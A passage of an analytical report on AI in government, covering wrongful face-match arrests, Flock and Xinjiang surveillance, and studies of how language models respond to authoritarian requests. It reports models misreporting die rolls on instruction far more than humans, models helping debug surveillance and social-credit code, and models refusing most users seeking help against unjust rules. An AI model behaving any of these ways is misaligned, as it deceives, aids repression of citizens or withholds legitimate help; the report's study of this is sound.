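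In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. Across this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents who were told to cheat fully did so roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although they lost money by refusing, while language models did so roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the time.

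Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most of the models.

These experiments involved lying about a die roll for a few cents, which is very different from running a police force, and no participant had to approve a machine's proposal. Still, the dial resembles many official instructions, because a manager can ask for more fraud cases or more arrests without saying that some of them may be wrongful. This complicates the idea that nobody in a chain of software and human approval has a bad aim, since someone may have had one and never needed to state it. A human subordinate sometimes refuses a bad instruction, so replacing that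 person with software removes one of the places where it could be stopped.

### A face match in Jacksonville

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs. The software returns candidates, meaning the people whose faces look most similar. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent.

In September 2026 journalists reported on a sting operation by the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, against people who solicit children online. The deputy leading the case arrested and interrogated a 38-year-old father of two, whom the journalists call Nick, for soliciting a child and unlawfully using a communication device. Nick had done neither. According to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026), the deputy had relied on AI "to jump to a conclusion instead of fully investigating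 the crime".

The missing step was to find evidence independent of the face search. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the error as treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they are only leads. In a case about online messages, such evidence could come from the phone or account that sent them.

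*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that Nick lost his freedom and $45,000 because of the arrest, and that a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

Other men have had similar experiences. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail for a Jacksonville car theft that investigators later decided he had not committed, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach, where police also consulted witnesses after the face search. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the software gave a 93 per cent match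 and that two witnesses then picked Dillon's photograph from a group of similar ones.

A 93 per cent match means that two images are very alike, not that there is a 93 per cent chance the person is guilty. The witnesses don't provide fully separate confirmation, because the software had chosen Dillon for looking like the suspect, and witnesses are likely to pick someone who looks like the suspect.

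Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose half of the people whom police put in photo lineups are guilty, and a witness picks a guilty person 80 per cent of the time. A witness picks an innocent person only 10 per cent of the time if police found that person through, say, a mistaken tip, but 60 per cent of the time if a face search found a lookalike. The chance that a person the witness picks is guilty is then:

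- After a tip: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent
- After a face search: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57 per cent

If a second witness judged separately and picked the same person, the first figure would rise to 98 per cent but the second only to 64 per cent. More people would have approved the match, but all of them would have relied on the same resemblance.

### Negligence, mistake or nobody's fault

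There is no sign that anyone intended to arrest an innocent man. Webster-Bass says the deputy did not act dishonestly. The sheriff's office had access to the software, although Sheriff T.K. Waters has said of an officer who offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". A search that returns a lookalike is working normally, even if police hoped it would find the culprit. Keeping intruders out of the system would not have helped Nick, and the software had no wrong aim to correct.

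On the narrow readings, his arrest was neither misuse nor misalignment. On the broad reading, the wrong match could count as misalignment, because police wanted the right person, and it also fits DeepMind's category of mistakes. But neither label covers the decision to arrest him without investigating further, which caused most of the harm.

"Misuse by negligence" describes that decision better. It is close to the EU AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't require bad intent. The Act doesn't apply in Florida, and the comparison works only if the supplier sold the software as a source of leads and not as grounds for an arrest. The term also extends "misuse" well beyond deliberate harm, so anyone who adopts it can no longer assume that the answer to misuse is to find and exclude a malicious user.

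One deputy could have prevented the harm by investigating, so it would be too generous to say that nobody was responsible. Responsibility was more spread out in Dillon's case. He is suing three agencies, including the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the statewide face recognition system, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had access to such systems, and a Jacksonville Beach officer swore the affidavit for the arrest warrant. But several people could each have stopped the harm to Dillon, which makes it the opposite of a structural risk, where no single change would have prevented the harm.

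Official discipline can miss the same harms as the two categories. Local prosecutors keep a "Brady List" of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. The deputy in Nick's case isn't on it because, a spokesperson told Webster-Bass, officers generally go on the list for offences such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes". That rule is sensible for a list about honesty, but it means that a wrongful arrest in which nobody lied isn't recorded there, however careless it was.

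If the sheriff's office changed nothing after several wrongful arrests, the case for calling the next one misuse would be stronger, because the office's leaders would know the risk they were accepting.

### What a reviewer needs

These cases suggest that a reviewer needs time, independent evidence and the power to say no.

Time is the easiest to measure. An official with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official can check only 21 cases a day, and the agency needs ten reviewers instead of one. An agency that bought the software to reduce staffing may be reluctant to hire more reviewers.

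Independent evidence has to come from outside the system's output, but it need not be hard to get. For the immigration officers in Puyallup, it was a photograph of the car's registered owner. Kupor recommends that hiring officials have access to the original documents and cite them in their recorded reasons instead of restating the AI's rationale. An equivalent rule for arrests would require an officer to write down what connects the suspect to the crime besides the match.

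An agency can also test its reviewers by adding 50 proposals it knows to be wrong to the real ones. If the reviewers stop only 10, they are missing 80 per cent of the planted errors, and human review offers little protection. The approval rate alone can't reveal this, because it can be high either when the software is excellent or when reviewers have no time to read the proposals.

A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities told the DOGE employees that some of their grant cancellations were unjustified, and they overruled him. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the official responsible for the welfare model had the authority to end the whole pilot and did so.

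## When those in control turn the system to their own ends

A reviewer with time, evidence and authority can stop a result that nobody wanted, but review helps much less when the people who run the system want that result. "Operator capture" is this report's working term, not an established one, for cases where people who control an authorised system use it for purposes their office does not permit. They already have the passwords and the budget, so they don't need to break in.

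Capture can take three forms. An official may use an authorised tool for a private or unauthorised purpose, like the clerk in the invented city who followed a former partner's car. A ruling group may redirect a whole agency so that officials serve the group by doing their ordinary jobs, and in the extreme case it may use the agency to seize the state. Or judges, auditors, journalists and others who should check the system may lose the means or independence to do so.

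### A number-plate search in Texas

In May 2025 an officer in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, used Flock Safety's number-plate cameras to look for a woman. The reason recorded in the search log was "had an abortion, search for female". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the search covered more than 83,000 cameras in 6,809 separate networks (EFF, 2025). Some of the cameras were in Washington and Illinois, where the law protects access to abortion.

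Sheriff Adam King said deputies were trying to get the woman to a hospital, not to stop her leaving the state. She had ended the pregnancy herself, and her family was "worried that she was going to bleed to death", he said in an interview republished in Reader Supported News' *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Flock supported this account, calling her a missing person who was "never under criminal investigation".

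Records that came out in October contradict them both. EFF found that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion, and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging the woman. According to the Dallas Observer, the case began at a house where a man showed officers what he thought was a fetus, and the camera search followed within hours. The Record adds that the investigation opened two weeks after the abortion, which makes it less plausible that deputies were rushing to save her from bleeding to death. They may still have worried about her, since police can fear for someone's safety while investigating her, but they were not treating her only as a missing person.

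This was less clearly capture than the clerk's case. Abortion is almost entirely illegal in Texas, as Marcus notes, and a sheriff's job includes investigating possible crimes, so the deputies' own office arguably authorized their purpose. But they also used thousands of cameras belonging to other people, some in states that had decided to protect abortion. When a network has many operators, an officer with permission from one of them can act against the wishes of the rest.

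Sharing also lets one agency search on behalf of another. The Barbed Wire (2025) reports that several Texas police agencies searched Flock's network for immigration purposes, although ICE had no contract with the company. The searches don't prove that ICE asked for them. If it did, authorised users ran the searches for an agency that wasn't a Flock customer.

The Johnson County search became public because it also appeared in the logs of police forces elsewhere, including two in Washington, and someone obtained those logs through public records requests. It also helped that the officer was frank about the reason for the search. If the log had said "missing person", nobody would have had much reason to examine it more closely.

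### What the Xinjiang platform collects

The Texas deputies used a general-purpose tool for a few hours. In Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, the ruling Communist Party has organised much of the police and civil service around a system for watching the population. Most of those the party has detained there are Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who speak a Turkic language.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on people in Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. The organisation obtained a copy of the app officers use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. They could not log in or examine the central system, so they learned much more about the tasks it assigns officers than about how it selects people to investigate.

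Its data come from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that identify nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries supply more. Officials also visit people at home and enter details such as height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. The platform raises an alert when, for example, a person:

- uses a phone, car or identity card registered to someone else
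- uses more electricity than the system considers normal
- has a phone that the system can no longer track
- stays abroad "too long"
- has a relative who has recently obtained a new phone number.

Officers must also record whether people use any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, among them WhatsApp.

Sources disagree about how sophisticated the platform is. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who studied leaked documents about it, described it as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seems to work by simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. For the parts of the platform visible in the app, the code is better evidence than Mulvenon's description, but no outsiders have examined the rest.

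### What the officers do

When the platform detects unusual electricity use, it sends an officer the meter reading and the dates. The officer asks the person for a reason and chooses one from a menu, which includes new appliances, renovation and being a farmer. The officer can also mark the person as suspicious because there is "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. As with Robodebt, failing to explain a discrepancy counts against the person, though here the result may be detention.

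In principle, this officer is a human check on the software, but the app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and logs their location when they submit information. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard on the platform's tasks that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". Human Rights Watch says that falling short can be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because officials considered disloyal are detained under the same campaign. An officer therefore takes a personal risk by clearing a suspect but not by passing the case on.

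A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones came with it installed in the country where he lived. The police wanted a receipt for the phone, and Inzhu sent one. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a "political education" camp.

### One week in June 2017

Four internal bulletins about the platform, all from June 2017, reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ, which published them in 2019 with a manual for running the camps. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), gives figures for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials reported these results:

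| Result | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone on the list deserved detention or internment. That is right if the count includes people officials could not yet detain, which brings the total to about 90 per cent.

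The bulletin doesn't list people whom officers checked and cleared. The 419 unexplained cases may be such people, or they may be a clerical error, since the figures for the four prefectures don't add up to the stated total either. Even if officers cleared all 419, they rejected fewer than one flag in fifty. In the invented welfare example, three in four flags were wrong even though the score was far better than chance. Either the Xinjiang platform was extremely accurate or officers weren't trying to find innocent people among those it flagged.

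The second explanation is much more likely. Officials listed the problems they met during the checks, such as people who had moved away, people using a dead person's papers, and students and public officials who were "difficult to handle". They did not list wrong flags. People who were hard to check were "risks within risks", and the command told officials to try harder to find them.

Other bulletins show what officials were to do when they were unsure about someone. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) concerns Zapya, a file-sharing app that ICIJ describes as popular where internet service is poor. Its developer encouraged users to share religious teachings. The platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the app and picked out 40,557, about 2 per cent, who belonged to groups such as unauthorised imams and their associates and had several "harmful tags". If officers could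 not rule out suspicion, they were to send the person to "concentrated training". *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had repeatedly opened and closed accounts, and requires a report on detentions within three days. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) applies the same approach to people from Xinjiang who had obtained papers at Chinese consulates abroad. If officials could not rule out terrorism, border guards were to arrest them as they crossed into China.

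The bulletins cover only a few weeks. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions* translates guidance for the platform's staff that was posted on a website where anonymous officials share model documents. The guidance's origin is hard to establish, but the project cites a similar description in a 2019 report from a county in northern Xinjiang.

### China's justification

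Experts on Chinese government documents think the leaked papers are genuine, and ICIJ reports that former detainees corroborated their contents. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the centres were for vocational training and preventing terrorism, that trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed, and that Xinjiang had not had a terrorist incident for three years. The camp manual requires double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year, which is hard to reconcile with the embassy's description.

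The violence that the government cites was real. Riots in the regional capital in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and attacks by Uyghurs from 2013 killed dozens more. Any government would have investigated. But three years without such violence don't prove that mass detention was necessary, because a much narrower investigation might have achieved the same. Many of the behaviours the platform flags have no clear connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concludes that countering terrorism is not a central goal.

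How to classify the system depends on what officials wanted from it. If they wanted to find terrorists, electricity use and new phone numbers are bad proxies, and the platform is misaligned on the broad reading, like Rotterdam's fraud model. If they wanted to control the population, it did what they intended. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness is part of the method, because people who don't know what is forbidden are afraid all the time. On that view, even a wrong flag is useful to the government. The bulletins support the view that the aim was control, since officials who wanted to find terrorists would presumably have asked how many of the 24,412 were terrorists.

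### Protest and facial recognition

Xinjiang is an extreme case. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the whole of China, asking whether police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether it then reduces unrest. For each prefecture, they compared news reports of protests, political demands and threats, 9,267 in all between 2014 and 2020, with police contracts for facial recognition. They picked out these contracts from nearly three million government purchases.

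Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. This correlation alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protest and more money for its police.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the two. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens, but it has no obvious effect on what software the police buy months later. The researchers found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when they used only the unrest that these conditions predicted. The method would fail if the weather affected purchases in another way, such as by harming the local economy. But controlling for local income and government revenue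 made little difference, and the weather did not predict purchases when the researchers ignored unrest elsewhere.

Testing whether the software works is harder, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that favours unrest, and found that it had less effect where police had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of facial recognition police had cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring eight extra incidents would bring six. Where police had also bought many surveillance cameras, the reduction was more than half.

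Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run or technologically advanced places simply have less unrest. But the main estimate is imprecise. Two of its four versions are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. The police also chose where to build up their stock of facial recognition, so other things they did there could explain part of the result.

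Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This may matter for capture, because with fewer officers on the street, fewer people there could refuse an order.

The study doesn't establish that these purchases amounted to capture. Keeping order is a normal police duty, and the researchers infer the political motive from the timing. They also say China's stability does not depend mainly on AI. Still, the results suggest police bought the software partly to prevent protest, a purpose that may not appear in the paperwork. One police contract in Heilongjiang province, for a system covering at least 30 million people, describes the aim as expanding an "identity information collection system".

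### Losing the people who could object

The Texas sheriff's story was discredited because police forces kept logs that outsiders could request, and courts held records that contradicted it. Yang Guoliang, a farmer in eastern China, had much less to rely on. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that local authorities ordered Yang's family off their land in 2009. A judge ruled the seizure illegal in June 2015.

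Within weeks, police used the Golden Shield, China's national policing system, to identify human rights lawyers and detained hundreds across the country. Officials then told the Yangs that the ruling would not stand and dismissed their lawsuit without a trial. More than a dozen cameras now surround their house. The family have tried about 20 times in recent years to take their complaint to Beijing, and masked men have stopped them, often before they could set off.

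In this case the surveillance system helped to remove people who might have restrained it. Xinjiang had few such people to begin with. Human Rights Watch found no formal way for residents to learn what information the platform holds about them or to seek redress, and the police ministry answers only to the party.

Neither misuse nor misalignment describes the loss of a check very well. Suppose a city's welfare score has so far been fair, and the city abolishes the score's auditor. Nobody has used the score to do harm, and the software still does what the city intends. But the next official who wants to use the score against a political opponent will be able to do so more easily, and the public will be less likely to find out.

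### Whose software, and whose intent

The table leaves out the immigration searches, because too little is known about who asked for them.

| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas search | Tracking deliberate; aim disputed | Authorised by the county; Flock defended it; other camera owners might object | No | Block such searches | Misuse only if Flock objects to the real purpose | Misuse, if the aim was to punish her |
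| Xinjiang platform | Yes | Developer is state-owned; apparently against Chinese law | No, if the aim was control | Neither | Neither | Misuse |
| Facial recognition after unrest | Yes, if suppressing protest is a harm | Authorised use | Not shown | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if suppressing protest is a harm |

Flock defended a search for a missing person, but the records describe something else, so its wishes are unclear. In the statements quoted here, it does not say whether it would accept a search for a woman whom deputies were considering charging. A rule against such searches could have helped, at least if officers gave their reasons honestly.

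The company that supplied the Xinjiang platform belongs to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, and so did the firm that wrote the app. As in the invented city's hostile district, nothing was done against the developer's intent. The narrow reading of misuse therefore excludes the detention of 15,683 people in a week but includes a clerk following one car, while the broad reading includes both.

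Foreign suppliers complicate this a little. Kang reports that IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield in 2009, and that a Huadi blueprint included the aim "Consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM now says that if anyone is abusing its older systems, "the misuse is entirely outside of IBM's control" and IBM did not contemplate it. If we take IBM at its word, it is the objecting developer that the narrow reading requires. But then the same police officer, tracking the same farmer, would commit misuse with IBM's software and not with a state-owned company's, even though the farmer would notice no difference.

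IBM's account is also open to question. In August 2009, a month after the riots in Xinjiang, IBM cited them in a pamphlet offering to help the Chinese government "ensure urban safety and stability". But IBM says it has prohibited sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. A supplier's intent can change over the life of a product, and it isn't clear whether its intent at the time of sale or at the time of use should count.

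### Authorised and legitimate

The broad reading has its own difficulty, because the Chinese government denies doing any harm and describes the camps as schools. Calling the platform misuse requires a standard that doesn't depend on the government's description.

Statute is the easiest standard to apply. In Human Rights Watch's analysis, many and perhaps all of the practices it describes break Chinese law. Police may search a phone only while investigating a specific crime, and need a warrant. No Chinese law makes it a crime to use WhatsApp or limits how long a person may stay abroad. By this standard the platform is misused. But if the legislature authorised all these practices, they would no longer count as misuse, even though the detainees would still be held. In the Texas case, whether the search was misuse depends on which state's statutes are applied, because the deputies searched cameras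 in states with different abortion laws.

A constitution is usually harder to change, and it can work well where courts are independent. An American judge relied on the U.S. Constitution to strike down the cancellation of the humanities grants. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence, but its courts answer to the party whose officials read the messages.

Human rights law has the advantage that no single government writes it. It allows surveillance only for a legitimate aim, under clear and public rules, with independent oversight, and when less intrusive measures would not work. Screening nearly 1.9 million people because they used a file-sharing app, and interning those whom officers could not clear, fails that test even if the aim was to stop terrorism. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and outsiders cannot enforce it there,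 which limits what the standard can achieve but doesn't make the judgment wrong.

Legitimacy is broader than authorisation, and people disagree about it more. A use is authorised if the user has legal and technical permission for it. To count as legitimate here, it must also serve a purpose the authority can defend in public, and the people it affects must be able to challenge it before someone the authority does not control. The Texas search was authorised, but the sheriff's public defence of it did not match the records, which is a reason to doubt its legitimacy. The Xinjiang platform fails both of these further tests. The Xinjiang government might reply that Western standards of legitimacy are self-serving, and it has called the United States "a true surveillance state". That may be a fair criticism of American policing, but it does not justify the camps.

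Of these standards, human rights law is the most useful where a state owns its developer, because it has definite content and the state cannot repeal it alone. Someone still has to apply it, and a state-owned developer is badly placed to refuse its government, whereas a private supplier can set limits on what its government customers do. Human Rights Watch could judge the platform only because it had obtained a copy of the app. It wrote to the chairmen of the two companies behind the software to ask about the system but had received no reply when it published.

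## How language models respond to a government's requests

Unlike the app that police carry in Xinjiang or the Robodebt formula, a language model can refuse a task. Developers train models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, so a model working for a ministry could say no, as a reluctant official sometimes does.

People disagree about whether a language model should comply with a government's requests. A model that does whatever its operator wants will also do what a bad operator wants. But a model that refuses its operator seems misaligned, at least under the narrow definition that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from, in which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want. They pose the dilemma for future systems that surpass humans at nearly all mental work. A misaligned system of this kind might take control from humanity, while an aligned one could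 allow the people directing it to take control.

The phrase "designers or users" covers two groups that can want different things. If a company trains its model never to compile blacklists and a ministry asks for one, the model must go against either the company or the ministry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, lists "knowingly cooperating with misuse" among the signs of misalignment the company looks for. A refusal that Anthropic would consider aligned is therefore misaligned from the ministry's point of view.

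### Why it is a trade-off

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want, so they can use it against everyone else. His argument makes the dilemma look inescapable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that his conclusion doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment" alone.

The group whose goals an AI system serves can be larger or smaller. If it includes everyone whose interests count morally, then logically no outsiders remain for the system to harm. But a welfare system aligned with both claimants and taxpayers would still need someone to decide between them when they disagree.

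Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out someone's long, complicated plan. Another partly aligned system might be dangerous on its own and still help a malicious user commit a single terrible act.

Finally, alignment can be static or dynamic. Suppose a ministry installs a model to check pension claims, and after an election a new minister tells it to list the pensioners who signed a petition against the government. A dynamically aligned model follows the ministry's wishes as they change, so it writes the list. A statically aligned model keeps the goals it had when the ministry installed it, so it doesn't write the list, but it may also ignore the new minister's legitimate change to the pension rules. Static alignment therefore makes misuse harder but misalignment more likely.

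Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is no strict dilemma, but probably a trade-off in practice. Their main reason is that training methods work for anyone who has them. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model useful and predictable, and would do the same for a developer with bad aims or one acting on its government's orders. A related method, constitutional AI, has a model rate the answers according to written principles. Its inventors acknowledged that it could also make harmful systems easier to train.

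The test results for Claude Opus 4.8 count against a simple version of the trade-off, in which a more helpful model is always easier to misuse. According to Anthropic, the model refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and is also harder to misuse. But Anthropic says it also makes "helpful only" versions of its models, without safeguards, and used one to test Opus 4.8. The company can therefore remove the refusals when it wants to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that a worse actor will have the same choice.

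### The Dictatorship Eval

In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall tested how models respond to requests for help gaining undue control over other people. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes 138 scenarios based on methods that past authoritarian governments used, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty, ranging from requests that state their purpose openly to routine programming jobs in which the software's purpose is clear only from the surrounding code.

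Hall gave the scenarios to five models and had language models score the answers from 1 to 5, with none scoring its own. A score of 4 or more meant the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent.

These differences almost disappeared in the programming jobs, where all five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database with no question about what the database was for. Opus 4.6 once declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents, but Hall calls such refusals very rare.

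State-linked users have already sought help with surveillance from language models. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The accounts had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

The programming results are hard to sort into misuse and misalignment. Suppose a government asks a model to repair a database for punishing protesters, and the model does so even though its developer prohibits such help. On the narrow reading of both terms, this is misuse, because the government intends the harm and acts against the developer's wishes. It may also be misalignment, because the model causes harm its developer rejects and could predict the database's purpose from the code. If the developer had no objection, neither label would apply on this reading, even though the model would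 have written the same code.

### What the test leaves out

Hall's scores have several limits. When he published them, he had not yet compared the machine judges with human ones. In some scenarios, the person asking works for a company, not a government. Hall also gave the models no system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes for a model, though a real ministry would probably write one.

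*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured authoritarian attitudes in the answers of 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States. A simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them more authoritarian. The study tested the models' opinions more than their work, and authoritarian answers were much rarer in realistic tasks than on questionnaires, so we can't infer from it how many of the refusals Hall found would persist under such a prompt.

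Models have also changed since March. When Opus 4.8 came out, Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that the new model had improved and that Anthropic now uses the test to both train and evaluate its models. Training on a test can make its results less reliable, because a model may learn to recognise the scenarios. Anthropic says that none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment share prompts with its training. This is compatible with Hall's account if the company trains on some scenarios and tests on others. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

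A later version of the test has 103 scenarios that Hall's team held back, at nine levels of difficulty. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, copied the scores from the public leaderboard in July 2026:

| Model | Direct requests resisted, March | All requests resisted, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most | 53.4% |
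| Grok 4 | Half | Not listed |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Just over 20% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 91.3% |

The columns aren't comparable because the July scores include the harder levels. The post is also careless in places. It gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores of 0 per cent overall and 100 per cent on direct requests, which can't both be right.

If the other figures are accurate, the best models have become much better at noticing what they are working on. Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 requests in which the harm emerged over a series of programming jobs, while GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, resisted 1 of 21. Opus 4.6 resisted 71 per cent of these requests, but in March it had gone along with almost all the programming jobs. The model was the same, so at least part of the improvement must come from changes in the test.

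### Questions about surveillance

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) found that ChatGPT can help people build surveillance systems, despite GPT-5.4's perfect record on direct requests. The free public version gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. It answered six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship.

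Models sometimes refused a request but still gave information that would help with it. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or "neutralise" dissidents, then described how such a system would combine data to find the organisers.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hall's direct requests announced an authoritarian purpose, whereas many of Hussain and Vincent's could have come from someone with an ordinary job. For example, either a stadium's security manager or a secret police force might ask how to run face recognition on 500 cameras. Much of what ChatGPT said is probably also in technical manuals. Hussain and Vincent argue that ChatGPT adds risk by collecting scattered information and adapting it to the user's situation, which would matter most to a state with few engineers. They didn't test this by comparing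 the answers with what a web search would find.

The researchers also say that the figure of 33 out of 55 describes their requests, not ChatGPT in general. One person labelled the answers, though labels from two language models, used as a check, mostly matched. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model it gives to visitors who haven't logged in, so the study may have tested a weaker model than Hall did.

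### Refusing the people a rule harms

Models can also protect a state by refusing to help its citizens. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines how models respond when a user wants help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. One invented user is a journalist working under authoritarian censorship.

They had a language model write 1,290 such requests. In most of them there was a good reason to break the rule:

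- an authority with no right to make the rule had imposed it
- the rule itself was unjust or absurd
- officials were applying a sound rule unfairly
- the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

The remaining requests, included for comparison, were about evading fair rules. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, and people reviewed a sample. Pattison and colleagues then collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the answers with the models' names hidden, and its judgments of whether an answer helped largely matched those of human reviewers.

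The models helped with only 24.6 per cent of requests to break a bad rule, compared with 4.2 per cent of requests to break a fair one. Some refusals were justified on other grounds because the user needed dangerous knowledge, but the models also refused 59.6 per cent of requests that lacked such a justification. They often grasped the problem, since they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in more than half of their refusals.

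"Refusal" is used broadly here and includes sympathetic answers that referred the user to a lawyer or an appeals body. That can be good advice, as it was for Australians with false Robodebt notices, because the tribunal repeatedly rejected the government's method. It is poor advice for Uyghurs, who have no one to appeal to. Governments made the rule in only about a fifth of the cases, and the rest involved landlords, employers, schools and others. But models helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, which is at least the right priority, although the rate was 32.9 per cent.

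GPT-5.4 was cautious with everybody. It resisted all of Hall's direct requests, but also refused to help about nine in ten of the people trying to escape a bad rule. Grok 4 was generally more obliging. It complied with half of Hall's requests and helped 58 per cent of the people trying to escape a bad rule, but also a third of those trying to evade a fair one. Claude and Gemini were better at telling these cases apart, though no model did it well.

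General caution of this kind tends to favor a state over its citizens. A model that reacts mainly to how a request sounds is likely to refuse the journalist, who has to tell it that she wants to get around the censor, and to help the censor's office, which can ask it to fix a bug.

### Obeying the authorised user

Developers could have a model obey anyone who has permission to use it. Hall states the case for this fairly, though he only half accepts it. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be about repression or about a council's newsletter, and the model usually lacks the context to tell which. Societies already have elections, courts and laws to control officials, whereas nobody elected the model. A ministry also can't run a benefits office with software that might unpredictably refuse requests.

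In the cases so far, most of the people who caused harm had permission to do what they did. Courts do correct officials, but slowly. Robodebt, for example, ran for more than four years. An obedient model would also replace subordinates who might have refused. In the die-rolling experiments, people refused far more often than language models did.

### Obeying the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, an AI agent should be loyal to the people it works for only within the law. The agent should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even if they order it to. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

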